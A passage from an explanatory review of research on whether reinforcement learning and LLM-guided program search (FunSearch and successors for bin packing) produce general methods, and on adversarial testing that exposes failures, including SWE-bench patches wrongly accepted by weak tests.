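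The novelty of the learned procedure is also debatable. Sun and colleagues argue that the puzzles need different reasoning from ordinary programming because they have only two kinds of node, though they also note that building a factory resembles constructing a finite-state machine, a standard topic in computer science textbooks. The experiment shows that RLVR can teach a model to write programs it almost never wrote before, but it is weaker evidence that RLVR can lead a model to an idea absent from its earlier training data.

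### Simulated balls

The second DELTA experiment tests how far a learned skill extends. The model has to write a program that simulates balls bouncing inside polygons and returns their exact positions at a given time. A physics engine supplies the correct positions, and a program counts as right only if it passes every test. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 easy scenes, 1,000 from each of six families: rotating balls, rotating boxes, moving boxes, gravity, several boxes, and several balls. Again, the success rate stayed near zero until around step 200, then jumped to about 70%.

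They then tested the model on scenes that differed from the training scenes in known ways.

| Test scenes | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|
| Same families and difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Slightly harder: faster balls, boxes with more sides | 50–75% |
| Medium difficulty | 15–50% |
| Hard | under 10% |
| Two skills combined, such as a moving box with gravity | 60–70% |
| A qualitatively different kind of motion | near zero |

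Before training, the model solved almost none of the harder or combined scenes. The results on the combined scenes are the most surprising, because the model had practised the skills only separately. OpenAI's GPT-5, without this training, solved about 30% of the easiest scenes with several boxes.

The last row includes scenes in which a ball bounces back and forth forever between two rotating polygons, one inside the other. The polygons turn by a whole multiple of one side's angle during each flight, so the ball always lands on a side that faces the same way. A program can use this regularity to calculate the ball's position directly. Sun and colleagues conclude that RLVR did not teach the model to find such new ways of solving a problem. But these scenes obey the same laws of motion as the training scenes, so a fully correct simulator should handle them too. The failure may therefore also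 mean that the learned programs are less general than their scores on combined scenes suggest.

### Mathematics with the strategy held fixed

The categories of harder, combined and new problems come from *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark with the same lead author. It has 40 generators of mathematics problems, each built around one solution strategy, and a program computes the answers. Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems at a time.

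Gains on harder versions of the training problems depended on the subject. After training on the two easiest levels of logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points on those levels and by 53 on the third. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Accuracy at finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers rose only from 6% to 10% on the third level. Training on levels one to four left accuracy on the fifth unchanged at 3%.

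In the test of combined skills, the model practised two kinds of problem separately and then faced problems that needed both. It learned the separate skills well, often scoring above 69%. In most settings, it improved by a few points on the combined problems. A model trained on greatest common divisors of integers and on roots of polynomials got no better at problems that combined the two, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

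The most demanding test requires the model to drop a familiar method. One training problem asks how many different five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, and splitting into cases by the number of c's works well. The corresponding test problem asks how many words of length n can be made from n − 1 copies each of three letters, for any n. Listing cases is impractical here, but the words can be counted by subtraction. Without the limit on copies there would be 3^n words, and the limit rules out only the three that use one letter n times, so the answer is 3^n − 3.

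On most problems of this kind, accuracy stayed near zero after training. In one setting it rose by 10 points, but the model was still using the old method, which happened to work on a few simple cases. For matrix rank, the base model already solved 70% of the problems that needed the new approach. RLVR raised accuracy on the ordinary problems by 56 points but lowered it by 30 points on those that needed the new approach, so the training strengthened one method at the expense of a better one that the model already used.

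On both benchmarks, RLVR extends a method to somewhat harder problems but rarely produces a new one. The results differ for combined skills. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine, since code for a moving box and code for gravity can go into one simulator almost unchanged, while combining two mathematical methods often takes an extra idea. That explanation is plausible, but the experiments also used different models and different numbers of training problems, so they don't isolate the cause.

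### Working backwards through string functions

DELTA and OMEGA mostly record whether the final answer was right. Pang and Wang also recorded how the model searched for the answer. In their string puzzles, the model sees an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and has to find inputs that produce that output.

One of the functions adds the last digit to the first, drops the last digit, and then replaces each remaining value with its remainder on division by 5. The task gives the output 424331344 and asks for three inputs.

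A model can derive them from the code. It copies the eight middle digits from the output (24331344) and chooses first and last digits that add up to 4. Choosing 4 and 0 gives 4243313440, 3 and 1 gives 3243313441, and 2 and 2 gives 2243313442. A model can also enumerate, guessing complete inputs and running the function on each until one works. One in 5^9, or 1,953,125, of the ten-digit inputs is correct, so enumeration is impractical here, though it can work for very short strings.

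Pang and Wang wrote 24 functions for which several inputs give the same output. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 of them and held out the other 6. Each training task had an output of 4 to 6 digits and asked for two inputs. The tests then changed the tasks in four ways:

- **More answers.** The task asked for 3 to 6 inputs.
- **Longer outputs.** The output had 6 to 10 digits.
- **Both.** The output was longer and the task asked for more inputs.
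- **Length change.** New functions returned a string one digit shorter or longer than the input, as in the example above.

The trained model scored about 90% on the six held-out functions with the original lengths and number of answers, and it used derivation in 85% of its attempts. By the usual standard of a held-out test, it had learned to solve these puzzles. It still scored above 80% when there were more answers. On the other three tests, it derived the answer in fewer than half of its attempts and otherwise used enumeration, often repeating guesses until it ran out of space. Accuracy was 6% when the length changed.

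Gemini 3 Flash classified each attempt as derivation or enumeration. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 96 of 100 randomly chosen attempts, which is accurate enough for differences this large. A linear classifier could partly predict the tested model's strategy from its internal state before the model had written any reasoning, so the model may sometimes have chosen a strategy before analysing the function.

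The remedy was to add tasks that looked less relevant. Pang and Wang replaced half of the training tasks with functions that have exactly one input for each output, such as reversing the string and adding 1 to every digit. Accuracy on the original kind of task stayed at 91–92%. On the length-change test, the model now used derivation in more than 90% of its attempts and scored 25%. Over three training runs with different random seeds, the averages were:

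| Length-change test | Several-answer tasks only | Half one-answer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts using derivation | 48.3% | 93.3% |
| Accuracy | 5.3% | 21.7% |

Pang and Wang explain this with their argument about credit. When only one of 10^n inputs is correct, guessing almost never earns a reward, so training favours derivation more strongly.

Pang and Wang tested whether the one-answer tasks helped only because they were harder or added variety. During training, the model earned lower rewards on the mixed tasks at first but higher ones later, so they were not consistently harder for it. One-answer functions are also easier in principle, because undoing one takes a single pass through the digits, while a several-answer function can branch at many positions. To test variety, they added a second set of several-answer functions to the training that used only such functions, so that it covered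 as many functions as the mixed training, but results did not improve. They also repeated the main comparison with the second set in place of the first, and mixed training again did better, mostly on the length-change test.

Harder training can still favour derivation if it makes guessing less likely to succeed. In two other experiments, Pang and Wang either cut the maximum response length from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 or added rules about which digits were allowed. Both changes increased the use of derivation, but the gains in accuracy were smaller and appeared on only some tests.

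Mixed training led to a better strategy, but about three-quarters of the model's answers on the length-change test were still wrong. When Pang and Wang used three one-answer tasks for every task with several answers, the model derived its answers more often than with equal shares but was less accurate overall. In one puzzle, the square of a running total had to end in 1, 1, 9, 6, 4 and 1 after successive digits. The model set up the problem correctly and worked through the first few digits, then wrote that it would solve for the rest "similarly" and returned two wrong answers. The larger share of one-answer tasks had given it less practice in finding several solutions.

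Some evidence suggests that the better strategy transfers to ordinary mathematics. The average score on six benchmarks was 35.1% for the original model, 35.9% after training on several-answer tasks and 39.8% after mixed training. But two of the benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 questions each, so the rise from 0% to 10% on AIME 2025 is a difference of three questions. On MATH-500, the model scored slightly lower after mixed training than the original did.

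### From small families to large models

These families reveal differences that mixed benchmarks hide. Pang and Wang's two training mixtures produced models with almost the same accuracy on held-out functions, so an ordinary benchmark would have rated them equal. The difference appeared only on a test with one known change, where one model was about four times as accurate as the other. The loss that OMEGA found on matrix problems would also disappear in an average over many topics. Sun and colleagues add that a mixed training set hides sudden learning, because each hard problem comes up too rarely for the model to master it. They recommend separately tracking the problems that a strong model can't solve in many attempts.

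A model's total score on a mixed benchmark can stay the same even when the set of questions it solves changes. On one language test in Wu and colleagues' comparison, a model solved 12 questions before RLVR and 12 after, but only 10 questions were in both sets.

Pang and Wang established the collapse into enumeration for one model on one kind of puzzle. They chose that model because it was neither too weak nor too strong for the puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 27.1% on the original kind of task after training, so its failures would have shown little about strategy. Qwen3-4B reached 97.8% after just 20 training steps, which left too little room for RLVR to shape its behaviour. The collapse may be common in stronger models on harder problems, or it may disappear as models improve.

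The families also allow few strategies. Derivation and enumeration are easy to tell apart on digit strings, but a research problem allows many mixtures of methods, which judges would have trouble classifying. DELTA's tests give exact partial credit, which most mathematical problems lack.

The largest model trained in these three controlled studies had 14 billion weights, and only DELTA used one that large. The comparisons with many attempts included models with up to 32 billion weights. In Wu and colleagues' table, the larger models lost fewer questions, but they also started from better reference models, so size may not be the reason. In 2025, Sun and colleagues reported that every model they tested, including GPT-5, failed on DELTA's hardest puzzles when it had not been trained on them.

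By 2026 leading models had produced procedures that nobody had written before, including a faster algorithm for 3SUM that Claude found. Such results show that a large system can go beyond the methods in its training data, but not which part of the training made this possible. To attribute this ability to RLVR, researchers would have to test the same model on the same problems before and after that stage, with enough attempts to detect a rare success.

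## Evolved bin-packing heuristics on wider benchmarks

A narrow family of tasks can expose a learned strategy's weaknesses, as the string puzzles did, but it can also hide them if the training and test problems both come from that family. Bin packing is a well-studied case. In 2023 FunSearch found packing rules that beat the standard ones on held-out tests, and other researchers have since run those rules on thousands of different problems.

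### How FunSearch evolved a packing rule

In online bin packing, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and the program must place each one in a bin of fixed capacity before the next arrives. First fit uses the first bin with room, while best fit uses the fullest bin with room. Both open a new bin only if the item fits in none of the bins already open.

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) wrote most of the packing program themselves. For each item, a scoring function rates every bin based on the item's size and the space left in the bins, and the program puts the item in the bin with the highest score. FunSearch changed only the scoring function, starting from best fit.

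In each round, FunSearch picks two earlier functions, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them into a prompt followed by the first line of a third. A language model writes the rest of the third function. FunSearch then scores it on the training problems and stores it if its packings are valid. To keep the functions varied, FunSearch maintains ten separate populations. Every four hours it deletes the five whose best functions score lowest and restarts each from the best function of a randomly chosen surviving population. The published results used about a million samples from the model.

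Davis (2024) points out in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* that the prompt doesn't name the problem or include the rest of the program. For bin packing, the model probably had a hint, because a comment in the published functions describes their inputs as an item's size and the bins' capacities. But nearly all the information about what makes a good packing came from the scores on the training problems.

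The heuristics were evolved on few problems, according to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). One search used 20 problems of 120 items each, with item sizes drawn uniformly from 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose among the resulting functions using 20 more problems of 250 items each, then tested the winner on four public datasets, OR1 to OR4, which have the same size distribution and bin capacity. A second search used five problems of 5,000 items each, with bins of capacity 100 and sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, here a bell-like curve that peaks near 39.

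The table shows how many more bins each method used than a lower bound on the best possible packing.

| Test problems | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1, 120 items | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2, 250 items | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3, 500 items | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4, 1,000 items | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
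| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The Weibull results were repeatable. Across ten searches, the excess on problems with 10,000 items averaged 0.44%, about a ninth of best fit's. The rules also kept working on problems with many more items than those in training. But the tests changed only the number of items, keeping the same size distribution and bin capacity.

### The rule for items of 20 to 100

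The best function for the OR datasets has eleven branches and depends only on the space that would remain in a bin after the item was added.

| Space that would remain | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 (six branches) | 0.9 to 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

An empty bin always scores 0.99, because even an item of 100 leaves 50 units free. The rule therefore never chooses a bin that would have 8 to 21 units left, so the different scores within that range have no effect. If some bin would have 7 units or fewer left, the item goes into one of the tightest. Otherwise it goes into the first bin that would have at least 22 units left, which may be a new one.

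This works because no item is smaller than 20. A gap of 8 to 19 units can never be filled, and only an item of size 20 or 21, about one item in 40, can fill a gap of 20 or 21. Best fit does not account for this and often leaves gaps of 18 or 19.

Suppose items of 70, 65, 80 and 85 arrive in that order.

| Item | Best fit | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | opens bin 1, 80 left | opens bin 1, 80 left |
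| 65 | bin 1, 15 left | opens bin 2, 85 left |
| 80 | opens bin 2, 70 left | bin 1, now full |
| 85 | opens bin 3, 65 left | bin 2, now full |

The two methods diverge at the second item, which would leave 15 units of empty space in bin 1. Best fit places the item there and ends up with three bins, while the evolved rule opens a second bin and eventually fills both exactly. If the sequence had stopped after two items, best fit would have used one bin and the evolved rule two. The evolved rule opens bins early and needs later items to fill them. The partly filled bins left at the end probably matter less as the sequence grows, which would explain why the rule's excess shrinks on longer problems.

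The rule also needs items of different sizes. If every item is 67, two of them in one bin would leave 16 units empty, so the rule gives each item its own bin and uses twice as many bins as best fit, however long the sequence is. The evolved rule therefore lacks first fit's guarantee of using fewer than twice the minimum number of bins, although this does not show up in the average scores on the OR datasets.

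### Ten heuristics on twelve datasets

In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested ten packing rules on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. The ten included five hand-designed rules (first fit, best fit, next fit, worst fit and almost worst fit) and three from FunSearch, which were the eleven-branch rule (FS1), a shorter rule evolved on the same training problems (FS2), and the Weibull rule (FSW).

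The other two came from *Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024). In their method, EoH, a language model describes each new rule in words before writing the code. A variant, EoC, uses code alone. Liu and colleagues evolved their rules on Weibull problems with the same settings as FunSearch's.

The datasets varied much more than FunSearch's tests, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million and from 27 to 1 million items per problem. Sim and colleagues left out OR1 and OR2 because the evolved rules had been trained on problems of the same kind. They shuffled the items in datasets designed for offline packing, where all the items are known in advance.

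Best fit came first overall, with an average excess of 5.85%, and was best or joint best on ten of the 12 datasets. FS1 came second and was close to best fit on most datasets, but it was never the sole best. FS2 and EoC each came first on one dataset.

FSW came last on every dataset, using on average 113.21% more bins than the lower bound. It matched or beat the other nine rules on only one of the 6,064 problems. The datasets included one of Weibull items with bins of 100, which differed from its training problems in the parameters of the distribution. On new problems from the training distribution, Sim and colleagues measured an excess of 0.37% at 10,000 items, close to the original 0.32%, so a copying error can't explain the poor results.

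EoH and EoC ranked in opposite order in the two studies. Liu and colleagues reported an excess of 148.63% for EoC and 2.24% for EoH on Weibull problems of 1,000 items. Sim and colleagues ranked EoC fourth overall and found it generally better than EoH. This difference seems too large to come from the choice of problems alone, so the two groups may not have tested the same EoC code.

Sim and colleagues also used a standard tuning program to adjust the numbers in four of the evolved rules. Across the whole benchmark, tuning improved two of them by less than 1% and made the other two worse. The experiment does not show, as they suggest, that the rules are too specialised for any amount of tuning to make them general, because the tuner used only five problems per rule, drawn from the rule's own training distribution. Tuning on so few problems can even make a rule worse on that distribution. It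 raised FS1's excess on OR4 from 2.47% to 5.16%, which is worse than best fit.

### Problems that favour each rule

An average over datasets depends on which datasets it includes, so Sim and colleagues also searched for problems that favour each rule. They drew item sizes from 20 to 100, and an evolutionary algorithm rearranged the order of arrival until one chosen rule used fewer bins than the other nine. Except for next fit, the algorithm found 100 such problems for every rule, including FSW, which came last on every dataset.

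They then mapped these 900 problems using ten statistical features of the item sequences. The problems that favour FS1 lie in the same region as those that favour best fit. FSW, EoH and EoC each have a separate region.

The next table shows how often each rule came within 1% of the winner's number of bins on the problems it did not win.

| Rule | Problems evolved to favour other rules | The 12 datasets |
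|---|---|---|
| FS2 | 28% | 27% |
| FS1 | 20% | 30% |
| Best fit | 12% | 40% |
| EoC | 10% | 13% |
| First fit | 9% | 20% |
| EoH | 1% | 1.3% |
| FSW | 0% | 0.07% |

FS1 and FS2 beat best fit in the first column but not in the second. The evolved problems use the range of item sizes on which FunSearch trained these two rules, while the sizes in the 12 datasets vary widely. The two rules therefore perform well on new arrival orders but less well on new item sizes.

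### Two thresholds instead of eleven branches

*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) examines why the evolved rules work. On 1,000 random problems with 500 items sized 20 to 100, one of these rules, FS1, used 2.0% fewer bins than best fit on average. On problems with fewer than about 90 items, it used more bins than best fit. The training problems had 120 items, so FunSearch never scored a rule on problems small enough to show this.

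FSW follows a similar pattern, with a bigger loss on short sequences, but its code is much harder to understand. For an item of size s and a bin with b units left, it calculates

f = (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³,

where c is the space in an empty bin. It makes f negative for every bin except those that the item would fill exactly. Then it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin listed just before it.

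Because of this last step, the choice can depend on the order in which the program lists the bins. Suppose the capacity is 100, an item of 50 arrives, and two open bins have 60 and 75 units left. The value of f is 33.5 for the first, 14.8 for the second and 4.1 for an empty bin. If the bin with 60 left comes first, its final score is −33.5, the bin with 75 left scores 18.7 and the next empty bin scores 10.7, so the item goes into the bin with 75 left. If the two open bins swap places, the bin with 75 left scores −14.8, the bin with 60 left −18.7 and the empty bin 29.4, so the rule opens a new bin.

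Herrmann and Pallez could not work out FSW's behaviour from the code, so they compared its decisions over 50,000 items with those of worst fit, which uses the emptiest bin. In their summary, FSW puts an item in a bin that it fills exactly, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the emptiest open bin, provided that more than about 20 units would remain, and if not, it opens a new bin. The number 20 does not appear in the code, and the real rule often departs from this summary, as in the example when the bins swap places.

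They concluded that FS1 and FSW rely on the same principle, and replaced both with a rule that has two thresholds, a and b:

1. If the item would leave at most a units in some bin, put it into the tightest such bin.
2. Otherwise, apply a standard rule, such as first fit or worst fit, to the open bins that would keep at least b units.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

For sizes of 20 to 100, the best version used first fit with a = 5 and b = 24. It needed 2.71% fewer bins than best fit and 0.71% fewer than FS1. For the Weibull problems, the best version used worst fit with a = 1 and b = 21. It needed 3.39% fewer bins than best fit and 0.12% fewer than FSW. All the experiments, including the tuning, ran in a few minutes on a laptop.

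The new rule also did best on the other uniform and Weibull distributions that Herrmann and Pallez tried. They tuned its thresholds for each distribution but left the evolved rules unchanged, which favours their rule. However, retuning two thresholds is easy, whereas nobody would know which part of FSW's formula to change for a new distribution.

The new rule has the same main weakness as the evolved ones, which is that it needs long sequences and few small items. Herrmann and Pallez describe a case in which it uses c/(c − b) times the smallest possible number of bins, or 1.19 times for bins of capacity 150 and b = 24. It does worse on a stream of items of size 67, where it uses twice as many bins as necessary because two items would leave a gap of 16, which lies between the two thresholds.

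Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on online packing with either of these distributions. Best fit, which is designed to work for any item sizes, was therefore easy to beat. They acknowledge that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find their simpler one, so FunSearch deserves some credit for it.

### The case for specialists

A rule that works for only one kind of item can still be valuable to someone who packs those items every day. On Weibull problems of 10,000 items, Sim and colleagues measured an excess of 0.37% for FSW and 4.00% for best fit, so FSW saves about 36 bins per thousand. They estimate that a FunSearch experiment costs $800 to $1,400. If each bin costs a dollar, the savings would cover even the higher figure within about 39,000 bins.

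Later searches used fewer calls to a language model. Liu and colleagues used about 2,000, and *GigaEvo* (2025) used about 200 while reducing the excess on Weibull items to 0.55%, compared with 0.68% for FunSearch. The larger risk is that the items change after the rule goes into use. A user can guard against this by simulating best fit on the same items and switching to it if the evolved rule performs worse.

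*X-evolve* (2025) aims to evolve a packing rule that generalises well, and uses separate problems for evolving rules, choosing the best one and testing it. Its rule beat first fit and best fit on two benchmarks and was comparable to FunSearch's. FunSearch also used three separate sets, but each search drew all of them from one distribution, so testing on them could not show how its rules handle other sizes.

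Liu and colleagues widened the test to bins with a capacity of 500 as well as 100. At capacity 500 with 1,000 items, FunSearch's Weibull rule had an excess of 6.75%, compared with 4.50% for best fit and 2.13% for EoH. EoH beat best fit in all six combinations of capacity and number of items, all of which used Weibull items, but it did not have the lowest excess on any dataset in the benchmark by Sim and colleagues.

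*HiFo-Prompt* (2025) extends this kind of test to a larger grid of capacities and numbers of items, with five problems for each combination. Its rule had an excess of 0.41% to 0.42% on the largest problems. The item sizes also follow a Weibull distribution, so the results show that the rule works for other capacities and numbers of items, but not whether it works for other size distributions.

### Fewer examples, more general programs

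When Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for a construction that worked for every size n, they found that its programs generalised better if they showed the system its previous best solutions only for small n. They used this approach for several problems, including Kakeya sets.

Another of these problems asks how far a stack of n blocks, each of width 1, can lean over the edge of a table. The answer is ½(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). Four blocks reach 25/24, so the top block can lie entirely beyond the edge. Georgiev and colleagues disguised the problem as an unexplained function that scores a list of numbers. AlphaEvolve found the correct form of the solution within one or two rounds, and in the next round rewrote the program using the sums 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The answer is well known, so the language model may have recognised the problem despite the disguise.

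Georgiev and colleagues think restricting the examples encourages more fundamental ideas. One plausible reason is that solutions for small n are often optimal, so the pattern is easier to see in them than in the imperfect solutions for larger n. They report the effect as a practical observation, without measurements.

The restriction applied only to the examples in the prompt, and the evaluator still scored each program on many sizes. Georgiev and colleagues also got better results when a single run covered a family of related problems, such as arrangements with different numbers of points in different dimensions. FunSearch's bin-packing searches instead scored every candidate on a single distribution of sizes and a single bin capacity.

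## Searching for inputs that break a procedure

A benchmark reveals only the failures that its problems trigger. For example, FunSearch's eleven-branch packing rule uses twice as many bins as necessary when every item has size 67, but its average scores on the standard datasets did not show this. An adversarial test searches for inputs that cause such failures.

### Why a search finds what random tests miss

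Random tests find failures only as often as they occur. Consider the rule that n is prime if it divides 2^n − 2. A tester usually needs thousands of random numbers to find a mistake, but checking composites in order from the smallest soon reaches 341, which the rule wrongly accepts as prime. That one failure proves the rule is unsound, but it doesn't show how common failures are, so users who care about average performance still need a random sample.

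A search that finds no failure proves soundness only if it covered every input. Running a sorting routine on all 13 order patterns of three numbers was an exhaustive search of this kind. When there are too many inputs to try, a complete solver can sometimes prove soundness instead. A solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, and a complete solver always either finds such values or proves that none exist. To check a procedure, the user enters the condition "x is a valid input and the output for x violates the specification". Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the procedure meets its specification on every input.

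In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) applied this to models that predict where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The data came from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, with four measurements per site. One model was a sum of decision trees that compare measurements with fixed thresholds. The thresholds divide the possible inputs into a finite number of boxes, each with a constant output, so the solver always reaches an answer.

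The model classified 82.5% of sites correctly but violated all four of Kumar's specifications. One required the model not to predict sliding at weakly shaken sites more than 2.5 km from the nearest bank or other drop. Only 4 training sites met those conditions, so a random sample of 100 sites would usually contain none.

Kumar then used the counterexamples to choose constraints for retraining, such as a rule that stronger shaking can never lower the predicted risk, and ran the solver again. A model with constraints on all four measurements met three of the four specifications, but its accuracy was only 67.2%. None of the 33 variants Kumar compared met all four specifications with an accuracy above 80%.

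### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Counterexamples can also guide the search for a procedure. In 2006 Solar-Lezama and colleagues published a method for this, which *TerpreT* (2016) describes as the core of Sketch, a system that fills in the gaps in a partly written program. The method, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, works as follows:

1. Propose a program that meets the specification on a small set of test inputs.
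2. Ask a solver for an input on which the program fails.
3. If there is one, add it to the test inputs and return to step 1.
4. If there is none, stop, because the program is correct on every input.

*CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) states step 2 formally. If σ(P, x) means that program P meets the specification on input x, the solver looks for an x that satisfies "not σ(P, x)".

Suppose the task is to return the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. The specification is that the output must be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. Programs may use x, y, addition, subtraction and one comparison. The search starts with a single test input and tries shorter programs first.

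| Round | Test inputs (x, y) | Shortest program that passes | Failing input from the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | return x | (0, 1), where it returns 0 instead of 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | return x + y | (1, 1), where it returns 2 instead of 1 |
| 3 | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | if x > y return x, otherwise return y | none |

In round 3, no program without a comparison can pass, because sums and differences always reduce to ax + by, and the three tests would require a = 1, b = 1 and a + b = 1. The solver then considers two cases to verify the program that has a comparison. If x > y, the program returns x, which is at least as large as both numbers. Otherwise, y is at least x and the program returns y. The proof covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, although the search stored only three.

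Each counterexample is new because the proposed program has already passed all the stored ones, so the loop must end if there are finitely many possible inputs. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) notes this for inputs made of true-or-false variables. With infinitely many inputs, the loop may run forever.

The loop also works with a weaker checker. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) points out that the checker only has to find counterexamples, not declare a program correct. With such a checker, the programs still improve, but reaching the end of the loop no longer proves the final program correct. The stored inputs don't support a statistical bound either, because they are not a random sample and they influenced which program the search kept.

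This weaker version suits large software projects, which no solver can check in full. In *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026), an AI agent edits the code, and each correction from an expert becomes a stored counterexample. The counterexample records the rule that later repairs must preserve and a bad repair that the automatic checks must reject.

### The worst gap between a heuristic and the optimum

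A heuristic need not give the best answer, so an adversarial search looks for the input on which it falls furthest short. Written as an optimisation problem, the search is to choose the input I that maximises

best possible result on I − heuristic's result on I.

*Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaOpt, a system that sets up the search for inputs on which a heuristic performs badly as a problem for a standard solver. One of its cases is a rule that Microsoft uses to route traffic on its wide-area network. The rule sends every demand up to a threshold along its shortest path and then optimises the routes of the larger demands.

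A small example shows how this can go wrong. Links of capacity 100 join point 1 to point 2 and point 2 to point 3. A longer route from 1 to 3, through points 4 and 5, has capacity 50. Users want to send 50 units from 1 to 3, 100 from 1 to 2 and 100 from 2 to 3, and the threshold is 50. The rule sends the 50 units from 1 to 3 through point 2, because that path is shortest. This leaves room for only 50 units of each larger demand, so the network carries 150 in total. Sending the small demand by the longer route would let the network carry all 250.

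Nobody can find the worst demands on a large network by hand. The search is also hard for a solver, because computing the heuristic's result is an optimisation problem inside the larger one. MetaOpt replaces the inner problem with conditions that only its solutions satisfy, leaving a single problem to solve.

For one large network, the search found demands on which the routing rule fell short of the optimum by 33.9% of the network's total capacity. When Namyar and colleagues restricted the search to realistic demands, in which few pairs of points communicate, the gap shrank by less than 1%. From the demands it found, they traced the gap to small demands travelling along long paths. A modified rule that uses the shortest path only when that path has few links reduced the gap by a factor of 12.5.

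MetaOpt also produced hard cases for bin packing. For a rule that packs the largest items first, it found the same examples that had taken theorists decades to discover. For a two-dimensional version of the rule, its examples helped Namyar and colleagues prove that the rule can need at least twice the optimal number of bins at every problem size. The evolutionary search Sim and colleagues used for packing rules compared the rules only with one another, not with the optimum.

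A gap that MetaOpt reports is only a lower bound on the worst case. To handle large networks, it splits them into parts and limits which values the solver considers, so it may miss worse inputs. Only a solver that completes the full search can prove that none exist.

### Test suites that accepted wrong code

For most software, the practical way to search for inputs that break a procedure is to write more tests. EvalPlus (Jiawei Liu and colleagues, 2023) expanded the tests for HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks, 80-fold and showed that the original tests were insufficient. *OJBench* (2025) found a similar weakness in small test sets for programming competitions, where every model's score fell as the number of tests grew.

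Larger tasks have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects and accepts a model's patch if it passes tests associated with the developers' own fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, noticed that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed for that fix. They ran all the developers' tests on accepted patches from three tools, and 7.8% of the patches failed.

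They then had a language model write tests on which the accepted patch and the developers' patch would behave differently. It found such tests for 29.6% of the patches. A difference is not always an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them to be certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were incorrect.

In one case, when a setting called "evaluate" was off, a mathematics library gave an error about imaginary coordinates for a point whose coordinates were real. The accepted patch removed the error by skipping the check whenever the setting was off, so the library then also accepted imaginary coordinates. A single test with an imaginary coordinate exposed the mistake.

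In *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model first wrote tests for lines of code that a fix affects but that existing tests never run. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and added tests that rejected them. Yu and colleagues ran the expanded tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025, and compared the method with UTBoost, an earlier tool.

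| Added tests | Tasks where an accepted patch failed | Accepted patches overturned |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 of 500 | 105 (1.0%) |
| SWE-ABS | 251 of 500 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. One task required a program to convert a database password to text before using it. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed.

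New tests can also be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) explains that adding tests never lets more wrong solutions pass, but it can make correct solutions fail. When many different solutions fail the same new test, they may share a bug, or the test may check for something the task never required.

Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found that the new tests for 53 of them required details specific to the developers' own patch. The figures in the table come from corrected tests. Even without those 53 tasks, the new tests overturn 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the total.

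### Problems altered so that the familiar method fails

People can test a reasoning model by slightly changing a problem it can solve so that the usual method no longer works. In *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), PhD students altered 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. They wrote two versions of each problem, one that the original method still solves and one that it doesn't.

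In one original problem, three of the ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three people give talks in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The second speaker can be any of the ten people, with the two neighbours in either order. That makes 20 of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices valid, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

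*SHAPE of Thinking* (Song, Song et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer open models on 115 of the problems. The table gives accuracy on those problems for both studies.

| Model | Original | Altered, same method works | Altered, method no longer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (2025 study) | 94.8% | 97.4% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (2025 study) | 92.2% | 95.7% | 79.1% |
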